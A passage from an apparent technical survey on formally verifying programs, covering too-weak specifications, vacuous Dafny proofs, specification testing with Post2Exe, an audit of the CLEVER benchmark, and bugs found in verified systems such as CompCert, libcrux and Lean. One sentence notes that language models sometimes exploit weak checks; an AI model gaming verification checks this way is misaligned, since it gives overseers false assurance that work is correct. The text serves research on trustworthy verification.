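| The order of the list makes no difference | holds | holds |
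| The result is never negative | fails | holds |
| The result is in the list | holds | fails |
| Adding a number to every element adds it to the result | holds | fails |

The faulty program provably satisfies all of the first three properties. On a list of only negative numbers, it returns 0, which is greater than every element, so the proof is valid even though the answer is wrong. Only one of the two halves of the full postcondition, "the result is in the list", exposes the fault.

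The property in the last row would also expose the fault, and a user can know this property without being able to define the answer. Subtracting 10 from every number in 3, 8, 1 should lower the result from 8 to −2, but the faulty program returns 0.

A solver can help check whether a postcondition is too weak by looking for an input with two permitted outputs. For the list 3, 8, 1, the postcondition "the result is at least as large as every element" permits both 8 and 9. If the result must also be in the list, any two permitted outputs are equal, because each is at least as large as the other. This test doesn't show that the one permitted output is right, since "the result is 0" also permits only one. It also doesn't suit tasks with several right answers, such as finding a shortest route.

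### A trusted program as the specification

If there is already a program that gives the right answers, the specification can be that the learned program always returns the same result as that program. This suits cases where the goal of learning is a faster program. The trusted program can be very slow, because the proof relies on its definition and doesn't require running it.

In an example from Serbanuta and colleagues' work on contest problems, the task is to reverse the digits of a 32-bit integer and return 0 if the result doesn't fit in 32 bits. The specification is a short recursive function on whole numbers of unlimited size, so it cannot overflow. The program uses machine integers, so it has to check for overflow at each step. To prove that the two agree on every input, Claude Opus 5.5 used the invariant that running the specification from the loop's current state gives the final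 answer. It found this invariant without seeing the published proof and finished its own proof in about two minutes.

Published standards can play the same role in cryptography. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes CryptoProver, which verified an existing Rust implementation of the ChaCha20 cipher against a specification of the public standard. The proof covers the portable version of the code but not the faster versions that use special processor instructions.

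A program proved equivalent to a trusted program also has the trusted program's mistakes. If an old spreadsheet macro starts its maximum at 0, a replacement that always agrees with it will be wrong on the same lists. A company may want this if its other software depends on the old behaviour. For the mouse videos, though, there is no trusted program to compare with.

### Specifications inferred from text or data

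Language models can write a specification from an English description, but less reliably than they write code. In Xie and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote correct code for 95% of the problems and a correct specification for 27%. The gap for GPT-5.5 was also wide, but smaller than Claude's.

Records of a running system can help catch mistakes in its specification, though they cover only situations that have already occurred. Dubray (2026), in *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?*, studied a restaurant's payment software, which has to keep the register, the card terminal and the payment processor in agreement. Dubray builds on a method that grades specifications against traces of what the real system did. Across seven models, the structure that the specification had to follow affected reliability more than the choice of formal language did.

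Another way to find out what users want is to ask them. *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (Barnaby, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents SmartLabel, a tool for learning programs that contain neural networks, such as one that crops photos of people holding baseball bats. If the network misses a bat, an ordinary learner may reject the right program because its output doesn't match the user's example. SmartLabel instead works with a set of possible labels for each object, and prompts the user for labels or new examples until all the remaining programs behave the same. It found the intended program in 98% of 112 tasks, with an average of about five rounds of questions. Its guarantee is statistical, because each set contains the true label only with high probability.

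Any specification inferred from examples has the same limitation, because it is a learned program that takes an input and an output and decides whether the output is acceptable. Suppose a learner infers from 1,000 lists that the output should equal g(list), where g is a function of 30 tokens that fits every example. The bound for short programs implies, with 99% confidence, that g is wrong on at most 13.7% of new lists. If we then prove that a program equals g on every input, the program has the same error rate as g, so the proof does not lower the 13.7% bound.

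The proof also doesn't extend the guarantee to other kinds of input. The specification "the larger of 0 and the largest element" fits every list of non-negative numbers, and the faulty maximum program provably meets it for all integers. A tool that collected properties true of every example could do even more harm by adding "the result is never negative", which the faulty program satisfies and the correct program does not.

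When a specification permits several outputs, a tester can use correct examples to find out whether it is too strict, because it will reject some of them. They can't be used to find out whether it is too loose, because even a specification that accepts everything would pass. For that, the tester needs wrong outputs, and there is no natural distribution to draw them from. The wrong outputs that matter are those of the program the learner will eventually choose, and the learner chooses from the programs that satisfy the specification.

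The proof still guarantees that the program and the specification agree on every allowed input. This is valuable if the specification is easier to read than the program, because a person can then look for mistakes in the specification alone.

### Verified programs with little proved about them

A program can pass a verifier without having any postcondition. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happened with a method from Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula (2025). In this method, a language model solves a problem in Dafny, and a compiler translates the solution into Python. The study used Claude Opus 4.7 to generate ten solutions to each of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a standard set of short programming tasks.

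Dafny accepted 99.1% of the solutions. Only 5.3% of those had a postcondition, and 1.9% had one that referred to a separately defined specification. For the others, Dafny had proved basic facts such as termination. Much of this is due to the method's example prompt, which shows a program with a few expected results but no postcondition. Dafny assumes those results during verification and checks them only when the program runs.

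Most of the programs were still correct, since 92.6% of all solutions passed HumanEval's basic tests. The evidence for this came from those tests, not from the proofs.

Vempaty and colleagues caution that a missing reference doesn't prove that a postcondition is empty. "The result is twice x" is a meaningful postcondition, but it fails their check if it doesn't mention the separate specification. A postcondition that names a specification passes even if that specification is always true. The 5.3% figure is therefore better evidence of the problem than the 1.9%, because a program without a postcondition has no stated result to prove.

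Their own system, VCG, accepts a program only if it has a postcondition that refers to a separate specification. They tested it on two sets of Rust problems, again with ten attempts at each. Of the fully verified solutions, 11.48% of 1,080 failed hidden tests on the first set, and 14.82% of 1,545 failed on the second, which was drawn from VeriContest. A wrong specification could cause these failures, but so could errors in the translation to Rust or in the tests.

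The paper illustrates the problem with a program that should return the largest number in a list. Its specification is named `MaxCorrect` but requires only that the result is not negative. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 satisfies it.

### Testing the specification itself

Xie and colleagues built a tool called Post2Exe to catch such specifications in VeriContest. It translates a postcondition into an ordinary program that checks whether the postcondition holds for a given input and output, then runs that program on right and wrong outputs. A postcondition is too strict if it rejects a right output and too loose if it accepts a wrong one.

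The correct outputs come from the benchmark's verified programs. To get plausible wrong outputs, Xie and colleagues had a language model write flawed versions of each program, made small automatic changes to the code, and altered some correct outputs directly. Each problem has about 2,250 wrong outputs on average.

Post2Exe could translate 85% of the postconditions, and people reviewed the rest. The process found 60 postconditions that were too loose, although experts had already reviewed the specifications. One task was to return the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 twice if the number was absent. The postcondition didn't require each result to be −1 or a valid position, so it accepted outputs such as −9 and −8.

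Vempaty and colleagues ran the benchmark's full set of checks, including Post2Exe, on the 1,316 VeriContest solutions that VCG had verified and that had passed the hidden tests. Only 41% passed the full set. The rest apparently had preconditions or postconditions that did not match what the problem required.

Testing a specification can reveal a fault that testing the program would miss. In the maximum example, a single non-negative list, 3, 8, 1, with the wrong output 9 is enough to show that "at least every element" is too loose, because 9 satisfies it. Once somebody adds "the result is in the list", the verifier rejects the program and returns a list of negative numbers as a counterexample, though the data contained no such list. The verifier can find this counterexample only if the precondition allows negative numbers.

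Post2Exe's evidence is statistical. If a specification rejects 2,250 wrong outputs drawn independently from some source, we can be 99% confident that it accepts at most about 0.2% of wrong outputs from that source. A program chosen because it meets the specification could still produce outputs in that 0.2%. Language models sometimes exploit weak checks, so their wrong outputs may be very different from those a tester thought of.

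Some specifications are hard to test this way. When Serbanuta and colleagues restated VeriContest's specifications for their own verifier, they could run 658 of the 1,007 against the full test suites. For most of the others, they either had an agent review each specification or reviewed a sample. They found none that was wrong or weaker than the original.

### Half of a benchmark's specifications were wrong

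CLEVER is a benchmark of 161 programming problems for Lean, adapted from HumanEval. Each problem has an English description and a reference specification written by a person. A model has to write its own specification from the description and prove it equivalent to the reference, then write a program and prove that it meets the reference. In the original tests, no system completed more than one problem.

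Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, ran three agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 on the whole CLEVER benchmark. An agent that could not finish a proof had to report whether it had simply failed, found an error, or found two reasonable readings of the description. The audit identified errors in 80 of the 161 reference specifications. CLEVER's developers reviewed and accepted every finding.

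In 48 of the 80, the error came from how the specification used Lean. For example, one specification required a divisor to be positive when it should have assumed that it was, so no program could satisfy the specification when the divisor was zero. Another was missing parentheses, so a program that always returned −1 satisfied it. Other specifications described the wrong task, such as decrypting a message instead of encrypting it, or finding the smallest prime instead of the largest.

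One problem is to find the second-smallest number in a list, but its specification never requires the result to be in the list. The same omission lets the faulty maximum program pass.

Proving programs correct exposed only about half of the faulty specifications. Claude proved a program correct against 34 of the 81 flawed entries, a count that includes one with a faulty helper function. It succeeded on 13 of the 17 entries where the error made the specification weaker, but only 21 of the other 64. A weaker specification is easier to satisfy, so a successful proof is poor evidence that the specification is strong enough.

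Comparing independently written specifications worked much better. GPT-5.4 and Kimi, which did not contribute to the list of 81 flawed entries, together flagged 77 of them. The method still misses errors when both writers make the same mistake, and three of the agents' specifications repeated the error in the reference. It can also pass two specifications that no program could meet, because CLEVER's definition treats them as equivalent. Claude proved two such equivalences.

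For 13 more problems, the reference was sound but the description had another reasonable reading. In one case, the agent's specification required the output to keep the order of the input, but the reference did not. A proof cannot determine which reading the user wanted.

CLEVER is a research benchmark, so its error rate is weak evidence about specifications that engineers have reviewed for years. But even in VeriContest, the 60 loose postconditions amounted to about 6% of the problems.

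### Bugs in verified systems

Even if the specification is correct and the proof is valid, the guarantee still depends on assumptions about compilers, hardware and surrounding code. Several studies have looked for bugs in verified systems and recorded where the bugs were.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems that keep data consistent across several servers. They found 16 bugs:

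- 11 in the unverified code that connected the verified part to the network and the disk
- 3 in the verification tools, including 2 that could make the tools accept incorrect programs
- 2 in the specifications

One server relied on a single network read to return a client's whole request, and it crashed when only part arrived. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months searching for bugs and found none in the verified protocols. They then built a toolkit that tests only the assumptions around the verified code, and it can detect 13 of the 16 bugs they had found.

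Studies of the CompCert compiler give similar results. According to *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs* (2019), intensive testing with automatically generated programs had found no bugs in CompCert's verified parts. The bugs that testers found were in the unverified front end.

There is some disagreement about where bugs occur in cryptography. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) describes nine years of experience with the HACL* library. Its developers twice found errors in the specifications, but users more often found bugs in the small amount of unverified C code around the verified part. Bhargavan also reported in February 2026 that nobody had found a bug in the verified code of a newer library, libcrux.

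*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) lists 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unverified code, including a byte-order error that caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in the specifications and proofs, including a wrong constant and a false proof. The two accounts may be partly compatible, because the running code can be right even when its specification is wrong. But a proof against a wrong specification gives no assurance that the code is right. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) also describes gaps in the tool that translates libcrux's Rust code for the prover, so the proofs may be about a program that behaves differently from the original.

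*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes a test of the Lean version of zlib that Claude wrote and verified. A Claude agent ran the code 105 million times on generated inputs, without knowing that it was verified. The agent found no memory errors in the library's own code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To reserve memory, the runtime added 24 bytes to the requested size. If the request was close to 2^64 bytes, the sum wrapped around to a small number, and the program then wrote past the end of a tiny block. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger this. The agent also found a way to crash the part of the library that reads archive files, which nobody had proved anything about.

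A compiler bug can cause similar problems. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* points out that if Dafny's compiler silently produces wrong code, the proof about the source program no longer protects the user, and a review of the source won't reveal the fault. Researchers have therefore tested Dafny's compiler and verifier with generated programs. The same kind of testing led to 50 bug fixes in Frama-C, a set of tools for analysing C code. There is still debate about how dangerous such bugs are in practice.

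Differences between compiled code and its formal definition can also make Lean accept a false theorem. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a function that extracts part of a text. The function should have returned an empty text when called to extract one byte at an enormous position, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Trail of Bits used a Lean option that lets proofs rely on compiled code to get Lean to accept that an empty text equals a non-empty one, then derived Fermat's Last Theorem from that contradiction. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days. Lean lists the use of compiled code as an extra axiom, so a check that permits only the three standard axioms, like the one Serbanuta and colleagues used, would have rejected the proof.

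*Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) reports a fault in Lean's kernel. The kernel failed to check part of certain complicated type declarations, so a malicious program running inside Lean could make the kernel accept a proof that 0 = 1. The proof used no extra axioms, so listing its axioms would not have exposed it. A second kernel without the same mistake could reject such a proof.
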